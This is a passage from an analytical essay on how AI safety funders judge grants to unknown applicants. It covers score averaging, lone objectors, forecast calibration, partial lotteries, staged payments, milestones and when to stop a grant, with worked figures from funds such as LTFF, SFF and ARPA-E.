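The Long-Term Future Fund used the same rule. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reports that the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 (30%). Its threshold depended on how much money it had. To find the threshold for a given budget, the managers ranked applications by average score and added up the costs from the top until the money ran out. The fund generally didn't save donations for later years, so a windfall would have lowered the threshold for the next applicants.

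One of the fund's managers said that a score of zero meant a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do harm. Scores far from the threshold were rough, because managers mainly wanted to know whether a proposal was above it. A 5 therefore didn't mean twice as much good as a 2.5, although averaging treats the scores as if it did.

### Two proposals with the same average

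Suppose three managers score the probe proposal 5, 4 and −1, and another newcomer's plan to repeat a published experiment 3, 3 and 2. Both proposals average about 2.67. The fund approves both if its threshold is 2.5 and refuses both if it is 2.9.

The managers agree that the replication is decent but not exciting. The probe's average score doesn't match any manager's opinion of it. The manager who gave it −1 may have discovered that the applicant copied the pilot results from somebody else, in which case the other two should change their scores as soon as they hear. The manager may instead fear that an AI company will cite a weak probe as proof that its model is honest. Or the manager may think that probes are a dead end, which is a difference of taste that discussion probably won't settle.

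The managers may also use the scale differently. When one Long-Term Future Fund manager only weakly suspected that a grant would do slight harm, they usually gave it a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave a negative score in such cases but offered to change it. With a threshold of 2.9, this difference could decide whether the probe is funded. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 average 3.33 and pass, while 5, 4 and −1 average 2.67 and fail, even if the third manager's opinion is the same in both cases. A fund can avoid this by asking about harm in a separate question and requiring a reason.

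A separate question would also help with severe risks, because the scale stops at −5. Suppose four managers give a proposal 5 and a fifth gives it −5 because of a possible catastrophe. The average is 3, which clears even the higher threshold. Putting the disagreement in money shows what the average hides. If the funder thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the probe's supporters are right and it is worth $120,000, and a one-third chance that the objector is right and it does $60,000 of harm, the expected value is

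$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 120{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60{,}000 = 60{,}000$$

or twice the cost of the grant. If the objector's fear is of $300,000 of harm, the expected value falls to −$20,000.

A funder should be most willing to back a proposal that only one reviewer favors when that reviewer knows the subject better than the others and can explain what they missed, the others are merely lukewarm, and a failure would lose only the grant money. Averaging works badly here, because a proposal scored 5, 1 and 1 averages 2.33 and is rejected. A lone objection deserves the most attention when it concerns harm or dishonesty, or depends on a checkable fact. Colleagues can reasonably outvote a reviewer who just finds the topic dull. If reviewers disagree about whether the method works, a small first payment for a test may settle the question more cheaply than another meeting.

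### When one person's enthusiasm is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one of its evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender states how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, giving out money according to each one's priorities (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the result, revise their figures and run the algorithm again. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder, decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

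The probe would do well under this system because either of its two supporters could fund it, and the objector could stop them only by persuasion. The replication might get nothing, since a recommender who scores it 3 probably has other proposals at 4 or 5 to fund.

The 2025 results show how much the recommenders' choices differed. Twelve recommenders were divided into three groups, called tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists what each track recommended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,561,000 from one track, $46,000 from another and nothing from the third. All of the $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came from a single track. Recommenders may give nothing to an organisation they approve of if they see no need to add to someone else's funding. But at least two recommenders publicly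 disendorsed the $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, which stayed on the list.

The fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's figures. This recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total, so about a tenth of the money was allocated by a rule similar to ARM Fund's.

Tallinn doesn't have to follow the result. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the process later produced a recommendation of $223,000 for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individuals make faster "speculation grants" on their own judgement, and adjusts those individuals' budgets over time through what it calls impact futures. The fund says applicants in the 2026 round need one of these grants to be guaranteed consideration in the main process, so an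 unknown applicant who wants that guarantee must first persuade one grantmaker.

A fund with an averaging rule may also end up relying on one person's judgement for each grant. The Long-Term Future Fund divided its applications among its managers. In the 2023 discussion opened by Zhang, one of them said that in the vast majority of cases, only the assigned manager evaluated a grant before the fund's chair quickly checked it. The managers were too overloaded to have much chance to disagree. The same manager guessed that they would have disagreed most about grants that risked bad publicity and projects meant to help people think better.

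Here is how the two proposals would fare under each rule:

| Rule | Probe (5, 4, −1) | Replication (3, 3, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average above 2.5 | Funded | Funded |
| Average above 2.9 | Refused | Refused |
| One excited evaluator is enough | Funded | Probably refused |
| One manager picked at random, with a bar of 2.9 | Two chances in three | Two chances in three |

### Making the judgement a forecast

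A manager who gives the probe a 4 must expect certain things to happen. The funder can ask for those expectations as probabilities with dates, which it can check later, unlike the score itself. Open Philanthropy's internal grant write-ups have an optional section for such predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reproduces the form, in which staff complete the sentence "With X% confidence, I predict that…" and add a deadline. Later they mark the prediction true, false or not assessed.

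The Brier score measures how far such probabilities were from what happened. For *n* forecasts it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose the web developer starts in January 2027 and the manager makes four forecasts:

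| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompts and code are public by 31 July 2027 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| By the same date, the probe beats a simple word count by 10 percentage points on the second family of models | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| An outside researcher publishes work using the prompts by 30 June 2028 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.64 |
| An AI company reports testing the probe by 30 June 2028 | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

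The errors add up to 0.94, so the Brier score, their average over the four forecasts, is 0.235. One surprise accounts for most of the score. Four forecasts are far too few to judge the manager, so a funder would need to pool forecasts from dozens of grants.

A funder that backs long shots should also compare its forecasting score with the score it would get by always stating the base rate. If only 10% of newcomers' projects succeed, a manager who knows this and gives every applicant a 10% chance will score about 0.09. That looks excellent beside the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but the manager has shown no ability to tell one applicant from another.

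A funder also usually can't score its forecasts about proposals it refused, whatever scoring method it uses, because those forecasts assume the applicant gets the money.

### How accurate grant forecasts have been

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 forecasts about grants across all the organisation's fields, and had marked 743 of them true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217. Since about half the events happened, always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the staff did only somewhat better than that. The figures below group the forecasts by stated probability:

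| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Came true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Overall the staff were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they had predicted, though only five of their eight near-certain predictions came true. They were much worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Events they called 75% likely happened hardly more often than events they called 55% likely. Prieto gives their resolution, a measure of this ability, as 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Staff wrote most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. This may explain the difference, since calibration mostly requires knowing one's own limits, while resolution requires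 research into each case.

The results could overstate how well the staff forecast, because staff usually chose their own questions and scored their own forecasts. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, often because the grant was still active, and these may differ from the ones already scored. Many questions were about practical milestones, such as hiring analysts or opening offices in two more countries. A good score on such questions doesn't show that the staff can recognise research that will matter. One forecast gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good" after two years, which is a more useful model for research grants.

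GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, published a more recent check in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). It covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about the others. They and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take. GiveWell also couldn't resolve some forecasts on time because they depended on its own unfinished analysis. A funder should therefore forecast "the probe works" separately from "the probe works by July", and choose outcomes that somebody will definitely look up.

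In both sets, events given a 10–20% chance happened about a quarter of the time. This is weak grounds for a funder of newcomers to raise its estimates for long shots, because hitting an unlikely milestone is very different from producing an exceptional piece of research, and neither organisation published separate results for newcomers.

Forecasts help little with claims about AI systems many years away. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from old forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

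### Accepting many failures

ARM Fund's comparison of itself to a venture capital firm works only if the funder makes many bets. Suppose each $30,000 grant has a 4% chance of a success worth $1.5 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. Fifty grants cost $1.5 million and produce two successes on average, worth $3 million. The chance that all of them fail is

$$0.96^{50} \approx 13\%$$

With only ten grants, it is about 66%. A small donor could therefore choose well and still see nothing but failures.

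Bad judgement is just as hard to detect. If the true chance of success were 2%, the fifty grants would only break even on average, but there would still be a 26% chance of at least two successes, which might convince the funder that its method worked. The funder also needs to choose projects that would fail for different reasons. Fifty grants for similar probes would be closer to one large bet, because a single discovery about how models represent lies could make all of them useless.

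A venture capital firm usually can't lose more than it invested, but a grant can do harm worth far more than the amount granted. Suppose each of the fifty projects also has a 1% chance of doing $3 million of harm. The expected harm is $30,000 per grant, or $1.5 million in total, which cancels the whole expected profit. Making more grants lowers the chance that they all fail but raises the chance of at least one disaster, which is about 39% with fifty of these grants.

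Funders should estimate a project's potential harm even if it could be a large success. Ambitious projects may need the most scrutiny, since a project capable of influencing a government could influence it badly. The Long-Term Future Fund said it would never fund a project it expected to be harmful on balance, however much money the fund had.

### Proposals that others have refused

Because of adverse selection, a funder may see an unusually large share of proposals that others have turned down. Suppose 100 newcomers apply to one funder and 30 of their projects are worth supporting. The funder picks 18 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. If the 75 rejected applicants then apply to a second funder, only 12 (16%) of their projects are worth supporting. If the second funder assumes 30% are, it will approve too many.

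How much an earlier refusal counts against an applicant depends heavily on the reason for it. If the first funder ran out of money after picking 5 of the good projects and 2 of the others, the second would see 25 good projects among 93, or 27%, so an earlier refusal would be almost no evidence against the applicant.

A member of Manifund's Manival team called the losses "pretty negligible" compared with the possible gains from growing the field, though he wasn't very confident. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed that the field had bigger problems, but thought this one deserved some attention because funders could do something about it. The commenter suggested that people donating six figures or more check with professional grantmakers first.

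Manifund's view is reasonable for a $30,000 grant to a newcomer. Many funders refuse newcomers for lack of money or time, and others never see their applications. In the 2023 discussion, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, and warned against reading much into a lack of Open Philanthropy funding. Still, a funder could easily ask the applicant to list earlier refusals, then email the organisations that made them. One Long-Term Future Fund manager said he gave Open Philanthropy's verdicts little weight in themselves, but sometimes asked for a quick explanation in technical areas because its staff often knew important facts that he didn't.

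Earlier refusals matter most when the other funders feared harm. Suppose 13 regrantors, as many as Manifund had in 2025, all consider a harmful project. Each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, and they judge independently. If any one of them can fund it, the chance that somebody does is

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$$

When several people can each act alone, the one who acts is often the one with the most mistaken view of the benefits, and adding more well-meaning people makes the mistake more likely. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Manifund didn't address this problem in its reply about adverse selection, although its right to veto grants gives some protection.

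Requiring a second regrantor's approval would cut the 49% to about 14%. It would also block some good projects. If each regrantor had a 15% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent proposal, its chance of a grant would fall from 88% to 60%. These figures exaggerate both effects, because regrantors don't all read every proposal, but they still support requiring a second approval only for projects that could do serious harm. The probe might need one if an AI company planned to use the results in its advertising, but a plan to repeat a published experiment on a small model would not.

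### Drawing lots

Reviewers agree so little that their scores can't reliably separate proposals close to the threshold. Suppose one manager's score is typically off by 1.5 points from the average that a very large group would give. The average of three such scores is typically off by about 0.9, so the difference between a 2.4 and a 2.7 means little. A partial lottery avoids ranking proposals on such small differences. Reviewers first remove the weak proposals and, in some versions, pick the best to be funded outright. The funder then draws lots among the rest. In *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, Stafford (2025) quotes the argument that chance already plays a large part in funding and that a lottery would "sanctify chance" instead of dodging it.

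Several public and charitable funders use some form of lottery. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*, published by a company that sells grant software, names the Health Research Council of New Zealand, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded grants of up to £10,000 by lottery since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that the applicant pool grew by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, and the share going to Black or Black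 British researchers rose from 2% to 3%. In January 2025, more than 40 award holders were independent researchers. According to the academy's head, rejected applicants accepted the results more readily (Times Higher Education, *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025).

The draw probably didn't cause most of the change in who won. The Asian share of applications rose too, from 13% to 19%, so the awards largely followed a change in who applied. An analysis of the academy's earlier rounds, reported in Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*, found that choosing at random would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The lottery may have encouraged people to apply who expected reviewers to overlook them, but comparing the years before and after can't rule out other causes. The academy doesn't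 yet know whether the research is better or worse, and it extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

For small AI safety grants, a lottery could save managers from long arguments over borderline cases. In the 2023 discussion, one participant thought a higher bar had led to more deliberation on each grant, when applicants were already waiting two months on average. Losing a draw also carries less stigma than being refused on merit, and newcomers who know they lost a draw have more reason to apply again.

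However, a 70% increase in applications would be a serious problem for a small team already flooded with machine-written proposals, since reviewers still have to read everything before the draw. A draw also ignores the strong opinions that a hits-based funder cares about most. The probe and the replication would get equal chances, although one has two keen supporters and the other has none. A lottery is safe only if reviewers have first removed every project that might do serious harm.

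A sensible compromise would be to fund the clear favourites, reject any proposal with an unresolved warning about harm, and draw lots only among proposals that score close to the funding threshold. Suppose a fund can afford ten grants of $30,000. It gives five to the highest-scoring proposals and draws the other five from 20 that scored between 2 and 3, so each of those 20 has a 25% chance.

The draw would also give AI safety funders a fair comparison, which they currently lack. Winners and losers would differ only by luck, so the fund could check two years later whether the money had made a difference. One round would produce five winners and 15 losers, which is too few to show much, but four rounds would produce 20 winners and 60 losers. If 10 of those winners and 12 of those losers had produced research that others used, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

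## Grant terms that put claims to the test

A funder can use a lottery to settle close decisions, but it learns nothing new about the applicants before paying them. It could learn more by holding back most of the money until it has seen some early work. Newcomers have the most to gain from this, because their applications contain so little evidence. However, grant terms also affect who can afford to accept the money, and some common ones suit a university laboratory much better than a web developer with two months' savings.

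### A small payment first

The simplest arrangement is to make a small grant and have the applicant apply again with the resulting work. Neuronpedia, a platform for studying the inner workings of AI models, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund. Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research began with $8,000 from the regrantor Neel Nanda, and a forum post about it led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest. These examples show how little money it can take to produce something a larger funder can inspect, but Manifund uses them to attract donors, so they aren't evidence of how often small grants succeed.

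In a staged grant, the funder sets aside the whole sum at the start and makes later payments depend on results. ARPA-E, a US government agency that backs high-risk energy research, manages its projects in a similar way. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency's staff meet each team every quarter and can change the budget, extend the deadline or end the project. Some milestones are "go/no-go": a team that misses one may lose its funding.

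Suppose a project costs $60,000 and has a 20% chance of being good. It is worth $300,000 if it is good and nothing if it isn't. Funding it at once has a net value of zero:

$$0.2 \times 300{,}000 - 60{,}000 = 0$$

Now suppose the funder pays $10,000 for a pilot that 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass, then pays the other $50,000 only after a pass. Of 100 such projects, 16 good ones and 16 bad ones would pass. The average net value per project is

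$$0.16 \times 300{,}000 - 10{,}000 - 0.32 \times 50{,}000 = 22{,}000$$

The gain comes from withholding the second $50,000 from the 68 projects that fail, which saves an average of $34,000 per project across all 100. Four of those 68 are good, and losing them costs an average of $12,000 per project across the same 100.

Not every applicant should have to run a pilot. If *p* is the chance that the project is good, funding the whole project at once nets 300,000*p* − 60,000, while starting with a pilot nets 210,000*p* − 20,000. The pilot is the best choice when *p* is between about 10% and 44%. The funder should refuse below that range and fund the whole project at once above it. An applicant who already has a convincing pilot and an independent reference might be above the range, in which case a second trial would mostly waste their time.

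A funder can do this calculation once for a whole class of applicants. In the discussion under the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a commenter guessed that managers made explicit cost-benefit estimates for only 5–20% of grants, partly because they often handled several similar grants.

### What can shrink the gain

The $22,000 assumes that the second stage starts immediately, that nobody leaves and that the pilot is fairly accurate. The table changes these assumptions:

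| Situation | Net value per project |
| --- | --- |
| Pilot as described | $22,000 |
| Delay between stages costs a good result 10% of its value | $17,200 |
| A quarter of the good projects that pass end because the applicant leaves | $12,000 |
| Pilot passes 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones | $4,000 |
| Half the applicants with good projects never apply | $3,300 |
| The same delay and departures, with a pilot that passes 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones | $1,100 |

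This table includes departures only from good projects, on the assumption that able people are more likely to get another offer while they wait. If applicants leave because they have no income while the funder reviews the pilot, the funder could pay everyone for one extra month. At $4,000 each, this would reduce the net value from $22,000 to $18,000, still more than the $12,000 left after the departures. Agreeing the review date in advance would also help and cost nothing.

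The fifth row is harder to notice, because people who dislike the terms never appear in the funder's records. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at major US research universities about hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to pursue risky projects. However, changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given research strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably affect who applies more than how recipients work.

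In a survey, the average professor would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last a year longer, but professors normally have a salary and other grants. Respondents with less access to other funding valued the extra time more, as did those who were more averse to risk. Both descriptions probably fit someone leaving a secure job for AI safety, so a two-month pilot may put off capable applicants who would have to leave a job.

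The web developer could perhaps run a $2,500 pilot at weekends and resign only if it passed. Applicants who can't do this need a longer first stage or a promise of pay while they look for other work. Repeated short grants also require repeated applications. UKRI is moving part of its budget towards larger and longer awards to reduce the burden on applicants.

### Paying people to get ready

A pilot helps only if the applicant already has the means to run one. Trattner and LaRosa argue that grant review tends to reward readiness. They imagine two researchers. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language, but has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. The other wants to study a popular English-language system and has all three. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels keep deciding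 this way, the small language will remain poorly studied because nobody studied it before.

A funder can offer a limited preparation grant and judge it by how much uncertainty it resolves. This would suit some newcomers to AI safety. Suppose an applicant wants to build a detector for models that mislead users by leaving things out. They might first need 300 example conversations and a workable definition of a misleading omission. A funder could pay $6,000 for these and ask two people to label the conversations separately. If the labellers disagree on half of them, the definition isn't ready, and the funder has learned this before paying for the detector.

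A negative result would be useful, and the applicant should get the full $6,000 preparation grant for it. In an ordinary pilot, an applicant who reports bad news loses the next payment, so they have a reason to make the results look better than they are. A preparation grant reduces this temptation if the funder pays for a clear answer, good or bad. The grant also has to be small and have an end date, because preparation can otherwise continue indefinitely.

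Trattner and LaRosa write mainly about universities, which could provide some of this help themselves. An unaffiliated applicant has no research office, so the case for a funder to pay for the help is probably stronger.

### Milestones and payment in arrears

The UK AI Security Institute pays Alignment Project grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. It will consider a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. At the end, its staff review a final report to see whether the grantee met all the agreed outcomes.

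Payment in arrears protects public money, since a grantee who disappears after a month has received nothing, but grantees have to finance the work themselves until the money arrives. The institute's Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project according to AISI's *Grants*, originally went further and paid only when a project was complete. Three months after launch, AISI switched to monthly payments in response to applicants' feedback, saying this would ease cash-flow problems, particularly for smaller organisations.

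An individual would find this harder still. Without the reserve, the web developer's budget is $28,500, or $4,750 a month. The table assumes that a funder paying in arrears takes a month to approve each report:

| When the funder pays | Savings the web developer needs | Most the funder can lose before seeing any work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in advance | None | $30,000 |
| Monthly in advance | None | $4,750 |
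| Monthly in arrears | $9,500 | Nothing |
| On completion | At least $28,500 | Nothing |

Paying monthly in advance looks much better for a newcomer. The funder could lose $4,750, but the newcomer doesn't need savings. ARPA-E's cost-sharing rules raise a similar problem for applicants without savings. Most of its grantees must pay at least 5–20% of a project's cost, although waivers exist. Some people told the National Academies that the requirement kept small companies out.

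Milestones create a different difficulty, because a grantee can meet a badly written one without making progress. These examples are for the probe project:

| Milestone | How to meet it without progress | Better version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write 2,000 prompts by the end of month 2 | Have a chatbot produce 2,000 near-copies | The funder draws 50 at random, and a reviewer finds at least 45 distinct and usable |
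| Reach 90% accuracy by the end of month 4 | Test the probe on easy prompts | Report the accuracy of the probe and of a simple word count on 200 prompts that only the funder has seen |
| Submit a report by the end of month 6 | Describe whatever happened | Publish code with which an outsider can reproduce the main result |

The better version of the month 4 milestone requires the grantee to run a fair test, whatever accuracy it finds. The funder then decides whether the result justifies more money. If the funder required 90% accuracy, a careful grantee who got 70% would fail, and a careless one could pass by accident. Applicants would also have a reason to promise less in their proposals.

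The funder needs perhaps an hour to write milestones like these and another few hours to prepare the hidden prompts. Reports also take time away from research. If a monthly report takes the web developer one working day, six of them use about 5% of the project's working time. One table of results and a paragraph on what went wrong would usually be enough for each report.

### Mentors and public updates

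A mentor can notice problems that a report leaves out. In the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their full application with an assigned "Research Sponsor". A panel that doesn't include the sponsor then assesses the application, which is sensible because people become attached to proposals they have helped to write. The UK AI Security Institute says the amount of monitoring after the award depends partly on how much help the project needs from the sponsor. The institute can also provide an expert researcher to discuss ideas with the grantee throughout the project.

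A private funder could make mentoring a condition of a newcomer's grant. One hour every two weeks for six months comes to 13 hours, or $1,950 at $150 an hour. With a mentor, the web developer might learn in the second week, instead of the fifth month, that the training prompts are flawed. The funder would also learn how the developer responds to criticism over several months, which a four-hour test or an interview can't show. But a grantee may hide difficulties from a mentor who reports every conversation to the funder. It would be better to agree at the start that the mentor will answer only a few set questions, such as whether the grantee is doing the work and whether another payment seems worthwhile.

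Public progress reports let more people check a grantee's work. According to Manifund, grantees in the grantmaking.ai round have to post an update every quarter and tell the organisers if they receive other funding during the round. Public updates also give newcomers a record to show the next funder. A six-month project would need only two updates, which is a light burden, but a problem that starts just after the first could stay hidden for three months. Grantees could also use a chatbot to make a bad quarter sound productive. A funder could ask them to link to dated code and data and to repeat their original plan above each update, so that readers can see what they have dropped. Grantees should still leave out details that would be dangerous to publish.

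### Paying for a finished result

A funder can also promise to pay for a specified piece of work once it exists. Manifund invites donors to make such promises through purchase agreements or "advance market commitments". Its example is a $10,000 agreement with the magazine *The New Critic* for three long essays. Someone who can write one essay can probably write three, and the buyer can read them, so both sides know roughly what to expect.

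Research is less predictable. Suppose the web developer has a 20% chance of producing a probe that meets a funder's specification, and the work costs $30,000 in time and computing. The prize would have to be $150,000 for the developer to break even on average, and they would still lose the $30,000 four times out of five. A funder can spread its risk over 50 prizes, but someone who spends six months working on one of them can't. Prizes are therefore best for work that an applicant can finish in a few evenings, or for a problem that several people were already trying to solve. Their great advantage for unknown applicants is that a funder that can test the result doesn't need to judge the person.

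A loan could cover the costs until the prize arrives. Manifund already handles loans and investments, including a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch, which said it would no longer have to juggle its cash flow constantly. But a newcomer whose project failed would owe perhaps $30,000, and few people should accept that risk for an experiment with a one-in-five chance of success.

Impact certificates move the risk of failure from the charitable funder to an investor. A certificate gives its owner a claim to the credit for a project. The investor buys one from the applicant in advance, and the applicant uses the money to do the work. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder may later buy the certificate for roughly what it thinks the result was worth. The charitable funder pays only for success, but the investor has to judge an applicant with no track record. Manifund lists impact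 markets and retroactive funding (paying for good work after it is done) among its many experiments, and still regards how best to allocate money to public goods as an unsolved problem.

These markets encourage reckless projects if buyers reward good results and ignore bad ones. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $600,000 of good and a 10% chance of doing $600,000 of harm. Its expected value is zero. But a certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so an investor who expects a funder to pay the full value of a success would pay up to $60,000 for the certificate. The funder should announce beforehand that it won't buy certificates for projects that were reckless when they started, even if they turned out well. Investors must also trust the funder to keep its promise to buy good ones.

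### Milestones for theoretical work

Milestones are harder to write when nobody knows where the work will lead. Staddon argues in *How to Judge a Basic Research Proposal* that engineers can plan their steps and costs, but in basic science the questions emerge from the work. A theorist with a fixed monthly plan might keep following it after discovering a better question.

The National Academies describe a similar idea from the economist Gustavo Manso. Short contracts with pay tied to performance and strict termination rules can work well when a researcher is improving a known method, but researchers looking for new methods need more time and more tolerance of early failure. On this view, the funder could hold the web developer to fairly firm dates for repeating published probe experiments, but should be more flexible with someone developing a new theory of deception.

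The funder can still ask what each stage should make clear. Suppose an applicant wants $40,000 for a theory of when training gives a model goals that its developers didn't intend. These milestones would be reasonable:

- By the end of month 2, write a definition of "goal" that two outside readers can apply to six toy systems. They should agree on at least five, or the applicant should explain what the disagreement revealed.
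- By the end of month 4, prove the main claim for a system with only two possible actions, or publish a counterexample.
- By the end of month 6, derive one prediction about a small trained network that a simpler explanation doesn't make, and describe an experiment that would test it.

A counterexample in month 4 counts as success, because it could save the applicant years. The applicant may also replace a milestone after explaining in writing what they learned and why the new question is better. A reader who knows the field should check that explanation, since an applicant who is stuck might also claim to have found a better question.

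A theory may already be developed enough to test. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report describes giving John Wentworth $35,000 for independent research to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Wentworth had already produced a large amount of work that the fund admired, so he was a much safer choice than an unknown theorist. But a funder could ask a newcomer to run a smaller test, of one empirical claim from a broad theory.

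### When to stop a grant

The funder should ignore the money it has already spent and compare the remaining cost with what the project may still achieve. Suppose $20,000 of the $60,000 project remains unpaid, and its chance of being good has fallen to 10%, which gives it an expected value of $30,000. The funder should pay the rest, even though it would not have started a $60,000 project at those odds. If the chance has fallen to 5%, the expected value is $15,000 and the funder should stop.

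ARPA-E has more experience of such decisions than most research funders. Each quarter its staff rate every project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (behind on major milestones and perhaps unable to recover). Over all the quarters that the National Academies examined, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter:

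| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If each rating depended only on the previous one, just over half of red projects would be yellow or green two quarters later. A rule that ended every project at its first red rating would stop many that might recover. The table probably overstates recovery somewhat, because a project that ARPA-E ended had no next quarter to count. Some ratings may also have improved only because staff changed the milestones, which they did in at least 45% of projects.

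ARPA-E doesn't automatically end a project that misses a milestone. Staff try to find out what the team has learned, then may change the target, move the deadline or drop the milestone. They have kept some projects going after several quarters rated red. The National Academies point out that a strict rule could end a good project because its leader had a short illness. But staff with this much discretion may find it easier to extend a project than to stop it. ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early (6%), while the average project gained $200,000 and six months.

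Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E's staff adjusted projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce early outputs than others that ended up a similar size. Staff may have identified the weaker projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the projects' work. ARPA-E's average award of $2.3 million can also pay for far more supervision than a $30,000 grant can.

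A small funder could manage with one scheduled decision, perhaps at the end of month 3 or 4, and a short list of reasons to act sooner. If the grantee has invented results, the funder should stop immediately and ask for any unspent money back. If the project has become dangerous, the funder should pause it and get specialist advice. A grantee who is ill usually needs a later deadline. If a fair test has refuted the central claim, the funder should stop unless the grantee can explain what the remaining work would add.

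In the grant agreement, the funder could promise a final month's living costs to anyone who reports such a refutation and writes it up. For the web developer, this would cost $4,000. If the probe failed its test at the end of month 4, the funder would save $9,500 by cancelling the last two months, leaving it $5,500 better off after the payment. The developer would also have less reason to hide the result.

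## What became of past grants to newcomers

Funders of AI safety newcomers have rarely published reviews comparing what applicants proposed with what happened. The few reviews that exist differ in who judged the grants and what counted as success, and most cover established grantees as well as newcomers.

### An outside check on the Long-Term Future Fund

The most systematic review, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), came from outside the fund and looked at grants from two rounds at least two years after payment. The larger round paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). Sempere searched Google and two forums for each grantee, then judged whether the project had done better or worse than expected. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

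| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

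If all six unknown cases had met expectations, the success rate would be much higher, at 74%. Sempere at first treated a lack of public traces as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Searches like this probably miss newcomers' work more often than established researchers' work.

"As expected" is also a weak standard, because a modest project can meet modest expectations. Sempere gave that rating to the fund's $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow because the centre had survived and moved its events online. He rated the $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos as better than expected because their average audience had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he didn't know whether any of those viewers had gone on to do or fund research.

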